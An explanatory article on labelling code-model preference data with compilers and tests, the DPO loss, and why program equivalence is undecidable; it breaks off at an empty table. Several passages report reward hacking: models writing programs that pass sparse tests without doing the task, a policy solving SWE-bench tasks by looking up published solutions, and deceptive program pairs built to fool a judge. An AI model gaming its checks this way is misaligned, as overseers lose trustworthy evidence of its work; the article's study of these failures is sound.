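# Labelling preference data with compilers and other deterministic checks, and why program equivalence is undecidable

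## Preference pairs, program correctness and the example used throughout

A language model that writes programs usually goes through several rounds of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) across a very large body of text and code. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. Many developers then add a round that trains the model on preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on the pair shifts the model towards outputs like the chosen one and away from those like the rejected one.

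When the outputs are chat replies, developers often pay people to pick the better one. Programs can be labelled more cheaply, because a machine can check some things about a program unaided. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results with known answers. A second language model can read the program and judge it. Any of these can serve as the verifier, meaning whatever issues the verdict on an output. A compiler is also a deterministic check, meaning that the same version always returns the same verdict on the same input. This consistency is useful in a label, but a consistent verdict may still not show whether the program does what it should, which is nearly always what the developers care about.

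### How a model learns from a pair

The outputs in a pair usually come from the model being trained. Researchers call this model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs. If each token is chosen with some randomness, the policy writes different programs when given the same request several times. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) sampled 100 solutions to each of 384 short Python problems, ran them against each problem's unit tests (small checks of individual behaviours), and paired solutions that passed with solutions that failed. A problem that the model always solves or always fails yields no pair, and the paper kept only problems with at least two passing solutions and one failing one. This left 183 of the 384 problems for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, and 261 for the largest, which has thirteen billion.

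Failing solutions carry information that developers lose if they fine-tune only on the passing ones. Gee and colleagues found that models trained on preference pairs solved more problems than models fine-tuned on passing solutions alone.

Their training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a shortcut. In the longer procedure that it replaces, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to push the policy towards high predicted reward. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs directly. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

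$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

where

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose");
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $N$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over all of them;
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$;
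- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this round;
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is above 1 if training has made $y$ more likely and below 1 if it has made $y$ less likely;
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1;
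- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training resists drifting away from the reference model.

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The second is that the ideal policy maximizes reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. This policy is the reference distribution with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the total rescaled to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the formula can use the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward.

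Suppose the reference model gives a correct program a probability of 2% and a wrong one 4%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. (Real probabilities for whole programs are far smaller, but only ratios enter the formula.) At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training the policy gives the correct program 4% and the wrong one 1%. The expression in brackets is now $0.5 \times (\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{4}) = 1.04$, $\sigma(1.04)$ is 0.74, and the loss has fallen to 0.30. The loss would be the same if the correct program had fallen from 2% to 1% and the wrong one from 4% to 0.25%. DPO raises the probability of the chosen output relative to that of the rejected one, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the chosen output has become more likely.

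The loss uses only the order of the two outputs. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this as convenient, because a coarse rule for scoring outputs is enough to build the pairs. A bare pass or fail from a compiler can therefore serve as a label. However, the standard loss has no input for how confident the verifier was or which property it checked.

### Syntax, semantics and wrong verdicts

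Syntax is the set of rules for writing a program in a language, while semantics concerns what the program computes when it runs. The lines `return A[0];` and `return A[1];` are both valid C++ syntax, but they return different elements of `A`. Real compilers check more than grammar, such as whether each name has a declaration and whether types fit together. In papers on training code models, "syntax" tends to cover all of these checks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization*, where they call compiler feedback "an infallible oracle" for syntactic correctness.

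The natural standard of semantic correctness for a translation between programming languages is functional equivalence, which means that both programs give the same result on every input, including whether they halt. Equivalent programs can look nothing alike. For example, one might find the smallest value in a list by sorting the list and taking the first element, while another scans the list once and remembers the smallest value so far. Programs that differ by a single character can also behave completely differently. Textual similarity to a known good answer is therefore a weak measure of correctness, and *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier measurements showing that the two correlate poorly.

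Correctness is difficult to establish mainly because it must hold on every input, while a test suite samples a finite number of inputs from a supply that is usually unlimited. Wu and colleagues go further and describe the correctness of a translation as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm halts with the correct answer in every case.

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the question it is used to answer. A compiler's verdict is almost always right about whether a program compiles, but if it is used to judge whether the program is a correct translation, every program that compiles and computes the wrong thing is a false positive.

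What these errors do to a preference pair depends on how they combine:

- A false positive paired with a wrong program that the verifier rejects puts one wrong program above another.
- A false negative paired with a correct program that the verifier accepts puts one correct program above another, and trains the policy away from a good answer.
- A false positive paired with a false negative gives an inverted label: the rejected output is correct and the chosen output is wrong.

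An inverted label does the most direct damage. In the numerical example, the policy has already learned to favour the correct program, and swapping the labels raises the DPO loss on the pair from 0.30 to 1.34. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma$ of the margin by which the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order relative to its label. That weight is 0.26 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.74 for the inverted pair, so the inverted pair's gradient is almost three times as large and points in the opposite direction. The inverted pair's weight increases as the policy favours the correct program more strongly.

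Training can tolerate some random inversions. If a verifier labelled this pair correctly nine times in ten, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log 9$, about 2.2, which still favours the correct program. When a deterministic check inverts a pair, it does so on every repetition, so no correct labels offset the error, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards the wrong program.

### The array-minimum pair

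Wu and colleagues open their paper with a small example for which several verifiers give conflicting results. The source program returns the smallest element of an array, and a model produces two translations into C++. Translation I compiles but always returns the first element, `A[0]`. Translation II finds the minimum with the library function `min_element`, but an error stops it from compiling. The few available tests all use arrays whose first element happens to be the smallest.

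| Verifier | Translation I | Translation II | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | accepts | rejects | I chosen, II rejected |
| Sparse tests, minimum always first | passes | cannot run, so fails | I chosen, II rejected |
| Fuller tests, minimum elsewhere too | fails | cannot run, so fails | none |
| Accurate judge of meaning | not equivalent | equivalent | II chosen, I rejected |

The compiler and the sparse tests rank the translations in the same order, but only the tests give a false verdict. The compiler checks only whether a program compiles, and it correctly accepts Translation I and rejects Translation II. The tests are supposed to detect wrong behaviour, but they miss the fault in Translation I. One more test, with the array 4, 1, 7, would expose it, because Translation I returns 4. Wu and colleagues call it reward hacking when a model learns to write programs like Translation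 I, which score well with the verifier without doing the intended task.

Adding the better test removes the pair, because Translation I now fails and Translation II still cannot run. It does not produce the label that a judge of meaning would give. Under a graded scale, the pair may remain. *CodeRL* gives −1.0 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails a test and +1.0 to one that passes them all. With the sparse tests, Translation I scores +1.0 and Translation II −1.0, the widest gap the scale allows. Adding the better test changes the scores to −0.3 and −1.0, so Translation I still ranks higher.

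Strictly, Translation II cannot be functionally equivalent to anything, because a text that the compiler rejects computes nothing. The table's bottom row instead judges the program that Translation II would be once its compilation error was fixed. The compiler's label is inverted if we compare the translations that way, but if we compare them as written, both are failures and the label only ranks one kind of failure above another. Which reading matters more depends on the use. Someone who needs working code immediately can use neither program, while someone who wants the policy to learn the right algorithm has good reason to prefer Translation II, which may be one small repair from working.

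The pair is an illustration and does not show how often such cases arise, but it is plausible. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, altered lines of working programs from MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems, and found that for some problems the faulty versions still passed every supplied test. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, recommend compilation and tests as the main signal for code translation wherever tests can check behaviour. Wu and colleagues in effect reply that translation datasets seldom have enough tests. They let the compiler decide which output is chosen and use a learned score of meaning to adjust the weight of each pair.

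### From execution rewards to execution-labelled pairs

Researchers used compilers and tests to score model outputs for some years before they used them to label pairs. The early work used these scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, rewarded a model with +1 when its Python code compiled and −1 when it did not, and also trained it to distinguish its own compilable outputs from its non-compilable ones. The share of code completions that compiled rose from 44% to 89% on average. They measured compilation and closeness to the original text, so the result doesn't show how many of those programs worked. The same year, Le and colleagues based rewards on unit tests, using the four-step scale above. Because a program can be scored this way only once it is finished, they also trained a second network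 to predict the outcome from the program text, and used its predictions to assign credit to individual tokens.

Work in 2023 tried to extract more information from each verdict. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) kept the same four-step scale and added points for structural resemblance to a reference implementation, a program that the researchers take as correct. For problems without tests, it used only the compiler. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) generated new programs throughout training, whereas *CodeRL* had learned from programs collected beforehand. It applied penalties to the line that caused an error and increased the reward with the share of tests passed, from −0.3 for none to +1.0 for all.

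The approach got its current name in late 2024, when *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program rather than a learned model of human preference scores each output as the policy produces it. Lambert and colleagues gave an output 10 points if it passed the check and 0 if it did not. They applied this rule to about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in instructions with checkable constraints, and left more complex verifiers, such as running code, to later work. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described large-scale training on rewards of this type, with a compiler and a fixed set of test cases scoring answers to programming-contest problems. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that large-scale training led to reward hacking against them.

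RLVR of this kind resembles training on preference pairs because both compare outputs for the same question. DeepSeek-AI drew sixteen outputs for each question and compared each output's reward with the group's average. If all sixteen fail, their correctness rewards all equal the average and the policy learns nothing from them. Similarly, a problem yields no preference pair unless it has both a passing and a failing solution.

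Pairs labelled by execution appeared a few months before the term RLVR. *Code-Optimise* and *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) both came out in June 2024. *PLUM* used GPT-4 to write tests from the problem descriptions, then marked solutions that passed every test as chosen and those that failed at least one as rejected. It discarded code that did not run, so Translation II would never have entered its data, while Translation I could have entered as a chosen output. Others have since combined pairs with direct rewards. In *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*, Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025) gave a translation a reward of 1 if it compiled and passed its tests and 0 otherwise, and trained the same model to prefer a group of equivalent low-level versions of a program to a group of inequivalent ones.

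In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) describe preference optimization as a standard technique for code models. They contributed finer labels by splitting each program into functions and testing each function separately, so that one faulty function no longer caused the correct ones around it to be marked wrong. They also tried replacing the test results with a language model's judgements. The language model too often marked correct functions as wrong, and the models trained on its labels did worse.

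## Why no procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent

No tool can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are functionally equivalent. Test suites accept some wrong programs, and language models acting as judges reject some correct ones. More tests and stronger models can reduce these errors, but such a tool would eliminate them, so its verdicts would make ideal labels. The proof that it cannot exist takes only a few lines, and its details matter because researchers who train code models cite the result when they explain their choice of labels.

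### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A decision problem is a collection of yes-or-no questions of the same form, called instances, such as "Is $n$ prime?" for every whole number $n$. The problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly and always halts. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers yes on exactly the yes-instances, but may run forever on the others. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* call these two kinds of algorithm decision methods and recognition methods. Every decision method is also a recognition method, but not the other way round.

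Whether a program halts on a given input is semi-decidable, because we can run the program. If it halts, we will see it halt. If it is still running after a week, we don't know whether it will halt later.

If a problem and its opposite (the same questions with yes and no swapped) are both semi-decidable, then the problem is decidable. We run the two algorithms side by side, one step of each in turn. Every instance is a yes-instance of one of the two problems, so one algorithm eventually halts and gives us the answer. An undecidable problem therefore has at least one answer, yes or no, that no algorithm can confirm in every case where it is correct.

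### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program halts on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that it is undecidable. Suppose that a procedure `halts(p, i)` always answers correctly whether program `p` halts on input `i`. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, and we can write this:

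```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        return
```

When `q` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(q, q)` returns yes and halts at once if `halts(q, q)` returns no. The answer is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can always decide correctly whether a program halts.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's paper contains neither the term "halting problem" nor this proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol such as 0. The printing question is easy to convert into the halting question and back, so Hamkins and Nenu think it reasonable to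 give Turing qualified credit. They find the proof in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene and the term in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

### From halting to equivalence

To show that equivalence is undecidable, we turn any question about halting into a question about equivalence. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$, and write two new programs:

```
def P(n):
    run M on x for at most n steps
    return 1 if M has halted, otherwise 0

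def Q(n):
    return 0
```

Both programs halt on every input, because `P` runs $M$ for at most $n$ steps. If $M$ never halts on $x$, `P` returns 0 for every $n$, and the two programs are equivalent. If $M$ halts after, say, 5,000 steps, `P` returns 0 for every $n$ below 5,000 and 1 otherwise, so they are not equivalent. The programs are therefore equivalent exactly when $M$ never halts on $x$.

Suppose a procedure could decide equivalence. To find out whether $M$ halts on $x$, we would write out `P` and `Q`, which can be done mechanically, pass them to the procedure and reverse its answer. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

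Equivalence is undecidable even when both programs always halt, because the argument never needs to compare a program that runs forever. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes equivalence as undecidable "when programs may not halt", which is true but leaves out this case. Forbidding open-ended loops would not make equivalence decidable, since `P` needs only a loop whose number of repetitions is known before it starts. *Faultless* (2026), which presents a technique for checking the output of neural decompilers (models that turn machine code back into readable source code), attributes the undecidability to iteration, meaning loops and recursion. This is right for programs that handle numbers of a fixed size. With integers of unlimited size, as in Python, equivalence is undecidable even without loops,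 because a single line can test whether given integers solve a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide whether such equations have integer solutions.

One might still hope for a perfect verifier for a single source program. The array-minimum example shows that this can fail too. Consider the following candidate translation:

```
def T(A):
    run M on x for at most len(A) steps
    return min(A) + 1 if M has halted, otherwise min(A)
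```

`T` is a correct translation exactly when $M$ never halts on $x$. So even a verifier that checked only translations of the array-minimum program would also solve the halting problem if it always gave the correct answer.

### Tests can refute equivalence but cannot confirm it

When two programs always halt, we can look for a difference by running both on 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. (This also works for programs that take arrays or text, since we can list their possible inputs in order.) If the programs differ on any input, the search eventually reaches it. Difference is therefore semi-decidable, but equivalence is not, because if both were semi-decidable, equivalence would be decidable.

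A single failed test proves that a translation is not equivalent to the original, but passing tests cannot prove that it is. If $M$ halts after a trillion steps, for example, `P` agrees with `Q` on the first trillion inputs and differs on the next one. We cannot compute how many tests are enough for an arbitrary pair of programs, because we could then decide equivalence by running that many tests.

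Tests can prove that two programs are equivalent when combined with other knowledge about the programs. If we know that each program computes a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in one variable, agreement on $d+1$ different inputs proves that they are equivalent. For instance, when $d=1$, two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line.

Without such knowledge, tests can still provide probabilistic evidence of equivalence, as Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe it. Ravuri and Amarasinghe quantify this evidence. If two programs disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, $m$ tests drawn at random all miss the difference with probability $(1-\delta)^m$. Ten tests miss a difference that affects a tenth of inputs 35% of the time, and one that affects a hundredth 90% of the time. With 300 tests, the chance of missing the rarer difference falls to 5%.

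We can also change the question to one that tests can answer. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) replaces exact equivalence with the condition

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[f(x) \neq f^{\star}(x)] \leq \epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the candidate program, $f^{\star}$ the target, $\mu$ the distribution from which inputs come, and $\epsilon$ the share of disagreement that we are willing to tolerate. By the calculation above, a program that passes 300 random tests probably disagrees on less than 1% of inputs. That conclusion depends on drawing the tests from the inputs that matter, and on fixing the program before drawing them. If a model trains for a long time against the same tests, it can learn to pass those tests in particular, and the formula no longer applies.

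Translation I, which always returns `A[0]`, shows how much the choice of tests matters. A random array of five different numbers has its smallest element first one time in five, so three such tests would all miss the fault with probability 1/125. If every test array had its minimum first, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

Two programs can differ in a way that is practically impossible to find. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) describes a program that copies another one except on inputs with a particular SHA-3-256 value (a fingerprint that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse). On those inputs it returns the word "Bananas". Whoever wrote the program can supply an input that exposes the difference, but a brute-force search for one would take longer than the age of the universe.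 Semi-decidability guarantees that the search ends but sets no useful limit on how long it takes.

### Programs that may run forever

If programs can run forever, even a search for differences can fail to find one that exists, because a program that halts on an input is not equivalent to one that never halts on it. If one program has returned 7 and the other is still running, the second might return 7 in the next minute, or it might never return.

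A search can still find any input on which both programs halt with different outputs. The search uses dovetailing: it runs both programs for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on, so that a run that never ends doesn't block the others. It cannot recognize that one program halts on an input while the other runs forever.

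No other technique can fill this gap. Let `P'(n)` ignore $n$, run $M$ on $x$ to the end and then return 0, and let `Q` return 0 immediately. These programs are equivalent exactly when $M$ halts on $x$, so a procedure that could confirm every difference could also confirm every case of non-halting. We can already confirm every case of halting by running the program, so we could then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. We have already used `P` and `Q` to rule out a procedure that confirms every equivalence, so neither equivalence nor difference is semi-decidable for programs that may run forever.

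Miceli Barone and colleagues prove something stronger. They show that no program can find an input that separates two programs in every case, even if someone guarantees in advance that the programs differ. From any program $A$ and input $n$, they build a pair that differs on exactly one input. That input is 1 if $A$ halts on $n$ and 0 if it does not:

- The first program, given 0, runs $A$ on $n$ and then returns 1. Given anything else, it loops forever.
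- The second program returns 1 when given 0. Given any larger number, it behaves as the first program does on the number one smaller.

If $A$ halts, both programs return 1 on input 0, but on input 1 the first runs forever while the second returns 1. If $A$ does not halt, the first program runs forever on input 0 while the second returns 1, and both run forever on every other input. Finding an input on which the programs differ would therefore reveal whether $A$ halts.

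Logicians classify undecidable problems by the form of the statement that has to hold. For programs that always halt, equivalence has the form "for every input, the outputs match", and we can check each match by running the programs. For programs that may run forever, the statement needs an additional "there exists":

$$\forall n\ \forall s\ \exists t:\ \text{if either program halts on } n \text{ within } s \text{ steps, the other halts on } n \text{ within } t \text{ steps with the same output.}$$

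Logicians call statements of this form $\Pi^0_2$ ("pi-zero-two"). Equivalence is $\Pi^0_2$-complete, so every other problem of this form reduces to it. Given a checkable relation $R(a,b)$, let $M$ be a program that, on input $a$, searches for some $b$ with $R(a,b)$. Every $a$ has such a $b$ exactly when $M$ halts on every input, which happens exactly when the program "run $M$ on $n$, then return 0" is equivalent to `Q`. General equivalence would therefore remain undecidable even if we had a device that solved the halting problem.

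In practice, researchers use a time limit. Miceli Barone and colleagues treat a Python program as non-terminating if it exceeds a limit chosen at random between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds. In one of their examples, one version of a Fibonacci function returns 0 when given −1, while the other keeps calling itself until it hits the limit. The limit ensures that every comparison finishes, but it can misclassify slow programs as non-terminating.

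### Rice's theorem

The halting problem also rules out perfect checks for properties other than equivalence. A semantic property of a program depends only on the function the program computes, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem, proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), states in its modern form that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

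The proof resembles the reduction above. For any non-trivial semantic property, we can assume that programs that never halt on any input lack it, because otherwise we can use its negation instead. Since the property is non-trivial, some program $B$ has it. Given $M$ and $x$, we can write a program that takes an input $n$, runs $M$ on $x$, discards the result, and then runs $B$ on $n$. If $M$ halts on $x$, the new program computes the same function as $B$, so it has the property. If $M$ runs forever, the new program never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore also decide whether $M$ halts on $x$.

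"Computes the same function as this source program" is a property of this kind. It is semantic by definition, and it is non-trivial because the source program has it while a program that computes something else does not. "Contains a loop" and "compiles with this version of the compiler" depend on the text of a program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. (Some languages have type systems rich enough to make even type checking undecidable, for separate reasons.)

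Rice's original theorem classifies programs by the set of values they produce, not by the function they compute. Rice also proved that, for any single set, the collection of programs that produce it is not even semi-decidable. The same holds for correct translations of the array-minimum program. A procedure that eventually accepted every correct translation and never accepted a wrong one would accept `T` exactly when $M$ never halts on $x$. It would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. Rice also showed that the theorem still holds if we consider only programs that always halt, or only the simpler class built from loops of predetermined length.

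An equivalence verifier that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about infinitely many pairs of programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could add a list of those pairs with the correct answers and obtain a perfect verifier. However, its errors can all be false positives or all be false negatives. A checker that accepts a translation only when it has found a proof of equivalence never accepts a wrong one, but it must reject some correct translations. A test suite with correct expected outputs never rejects a correct program that finishes in time, but it must accept some wrong programs.

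### A neural network is an algorithm too

These results also apply to language models, even though they learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The halting proof covers every procedure, however it was produced. Turing argued in 1936 that his machines can perform every operation a person uses when computing a number. A neural network adds and multiplies numbers of limited precision, which such a machine can also do. A judge model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its answer is therefore an algorithm that always halts.

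Randomness does not remove this limit. Suppose a judge picked its tokens at random and gave the right answer more than half the time on every pair of programs. An ordinary program could go through every answer the judge might write, add up the probabilities of "equivalent" and "not equivalent", and report the likelier verdict. That program would decide equivalence, which is impossible, so no such judge exists. A judge that can reason for longer, run code or call other models is still an algorithm, so the same limit applies.

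For any judge that always answers, we can even describe a program that it gets wrong. The program contains a copy of the judge and, by a standard programming trick, has access to its own text. Given an array, the program runs the judge to check whether its own text is a correct translation of the array-minimum program. It returns the minimum plus one if the judge answers yes, and the minimum if the judge answers no. Miceli Barone and colleagues use a similar construction, which they admit is unwieldy. They conclude that a model that writes deceptive program pairs can in principle always find new ones that a given judge gets wrong.

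Such programs are very unlike the code a policy usually writes, so the theorem gives little idea of how often a judge errs in practice. Miceli Barone and colleagues measured this for one kind of task. One model changed short Python exercises so that they behaved differently on at least one input, and a second model had to find such an input. The second model was based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. One round of training raised its success rate from 88.4% to 91.7% on pairs made from exercises outside its training data.

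### Where equivalence is decidable

Rice noted a limit to the theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Undecidability applies to an infinite collection of questions, never to a single one, and we can often settle a particular pair by ordinary reasoning. For example, suppose the sorting and scanning programs for finding the smallest value are given a non-empty array. After the scan reads the first element, the value it has stored is the smallest read so far. Each further step keeps this true, so the program returns the minimum of the whole array. Sorting puts the minimum first, so the other program returns it as well. This argument covers every non-empty array, which no finite set of tests could do.

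Software can automate arguments like this. *Faultless* describes translation validation, in which a tool checks that a program still has the same meaning after a compiler has optimized it. Such a tool may be unable to decide whether some pairs of programs are equivalent, but this doesn't make the proofs it finds less reliable.

A general procedure can also decide equivalence for some whole classes of programs. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. To compare two of them, we feed both the same symbols and track the pair of states they are in. Machines with 10 and 12 states have at most 120 such pairs, so we can check every pair they can reach. The machines are equivalent if none of these pairs has one machine accepting and the other rejecting. Deterministic pushdown automata add a stack, a memory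 in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. The stack can grow without limit, so the same method fails, and the question stayed open for decades until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that their equivalence is decidable. If a pushdown automaton can choose between several possible moves, equivalence is undecidable.

| Programs compared | Can a general procedure confirm every equivalence? | Can a general procedure confirm every difference? |
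|---|---|---|
| Finite automata and deterministic pushdown automata | yes | yes |
| Always halt, finitely many inputs | yes, by trying every input | yes, by trying every input |
| Always halt, unlimited inputs | no | yes, by search |
| May run forever | no | no |

Testing every input is often impractical. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer running a billion tests a second can check in under five seconds. A function that takes two such numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and the same computer would need about 585 years. An array of ten 32-bit numbers has $2^{320}$ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can avoid this enumeration. For example, we can prove that `a + b` equals `b + a` without running $2^{64}$ tests, and engineers who check circuit designs rely on such shortcuts. Still,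 Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that exact equivalence is coNP-hard in general, and no known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the programs.

The undecidability theorems apply to idealized programs with unlimited memory, which we use to reason about real computers. Real computers have limited memory. A machine with $b$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^b$ states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever, so in principle we can always determine whether it halts. But one kilobyte of memory already allows $2^{8192}$ states, so the obstacle on real machines is the size of the search.

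### Undecidability and the choice of label

Wu and colleagues build preference pairs by letting the compiler decide which output is chosen. They explain that this is more reliable than judging correctness because compilation is deterministic, while "determining the absolute correctness of a translation remains an undecidable problem". In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen Team argued that "a perfect verifier is not a realistic target" for coding agents, and cited Rice's theorem in a footnote as independent support.

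The Qwen Team's use of the theorem is sound if "perfect" means correct about the behaviour of every possible program. The argument by Wu and colleagues has a gap, because it compares the compiler's accuracy on one question with the accuracy of semantic checks on another. Whether a program compiles is decidable, and so is whether it returns the expected outputs on ten given inputs within five seconds. Both checks are deterministic if the program and its environment behave the same way each time. But neither can establish whether the translation is correct on every input, which is the undecidable question. Undecidability therefore limits the compiler's result as a label for correctness just as much as it limits the tests.

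A program that does not compile cannot pass any test, so a test suite accepts only programs that the compiler also accepts. If the expected outputs are correct and the time limit is generous, the tests remove some of the compiler's false positives and add no false negatives. Fewer errors may not improve training, however, because a verifier that accepts very little yields few pairs (the better test removed the array-minimum pair altogether), and a policy might learn more from many rough labels than from a few accurate ones. Only experiments can show whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of pairs.

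In one such experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two models, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on pairs labelled by the compiler alone and, separately, on pairs meant to capture meaning. Testing both models on six translation directions and two benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Training on the compiler's labels gave better results in 14, worse in 7 and equal in 3. The average advantage was about one percentage point, and two thirds of it came from C++-to-Python translation.

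The compiler's labels did better in these figures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because the two sets of pairs also differed in who wrote the chosen output. In the pairs meant to capture meaning, the chosen output was a reference translation from the dataset, whereas in the compiler's pairs the policy had written both outputs. The full method of Wu and colleagues, which adds a learned score of meaning to the compiler's labels, matched or beat both alternatives in all 24 comparisons. An approximate judgment of meaning was evidently useful, even though equivalence is undecidable. The researchers also relied on tests to measure these results, about ten per task on one benchmark and seven on the other.

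The scarcity of tests is a better argument for using the compiler, and it does not depend on undecidability. Each program in the dataset that Wu and colleagues train on has only one example test. The argument would not hold for a dataset with thorough tests.

The Qwen Team starts from the same theorem but recommends nearly the opposite, which is to keep improving approximate checks of behaviour as the policy improves. In one experiment, the team filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and monitored the policy for shortcuts such as looking up the published solution. On three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the share of tasks the policy solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The verifier remained imperfect, as the theorem requires, but was far more useful than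 before.

Many errors in verifiers are unrelated to undecidability. Miceli Barone and colleagues found that an early version of their checking software compared Python outputs by identity (whether they were the same object in memory) instead of by value. It also failed to reject inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some of the program pairs they used to train one evaluator did not differ on the input that was supposed to distinguish them. They corrected the software and retrained the evaluator.

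### When the intended behaviour is unclear

Even with a perfect test of equivalence, someone would still need to specify what the program should be equivalent to. The Qwen Team treats this as a separate difficulty, which arises because people seldom state everything they want and often notice an omission only when they see a program that exploits it. The software tasks the team examined included instructions of only a few words, instructions that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required the program to reproduce a typo.

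Translation suffers less from this problem because the source program specifies most, though not always all, of the behaviour. Python integers have no fixed size limit, whereas a signed 32-bit integer in C++ cannot hold the sum of two billion and two billion. If a Python program adds two numbers and its C++ translation uses signed 32-bit integers, the translation is wrong under a strict reading but works for someone who only adds small numbers. Someone has to decide which inputs count before a proof or a test can settle whether the translation is correct.

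Ravuri and Amarasinghe found signs that errors caused by unclear intentions can remain after other errors are filtered out. They had language models write 100 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and ran all of them on model-generated inputs. They grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input, and returned an answer only if the largest group was big enough. The share of returned answers that were wrong fell from about 65% to 2%. They examined the remaining mistakes by hand and traced them to misreadings of the problem. In those cases many programs produced the same wrong outputs, so even a perfect test of equivalence between them would not have caught the mistake.

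## What a successful compilation certifies and what it leaves open

A developer can check a program mechanically in several ways, from parsing its text to proving that it computes the same function as the original. The table lists five checks from weakest to strongest. The stronger checks establish more about what the program does but need more material, such as test inputs, expected outputs or a formal description of the language.

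| Check | What a pass establishes | What a fail establishes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
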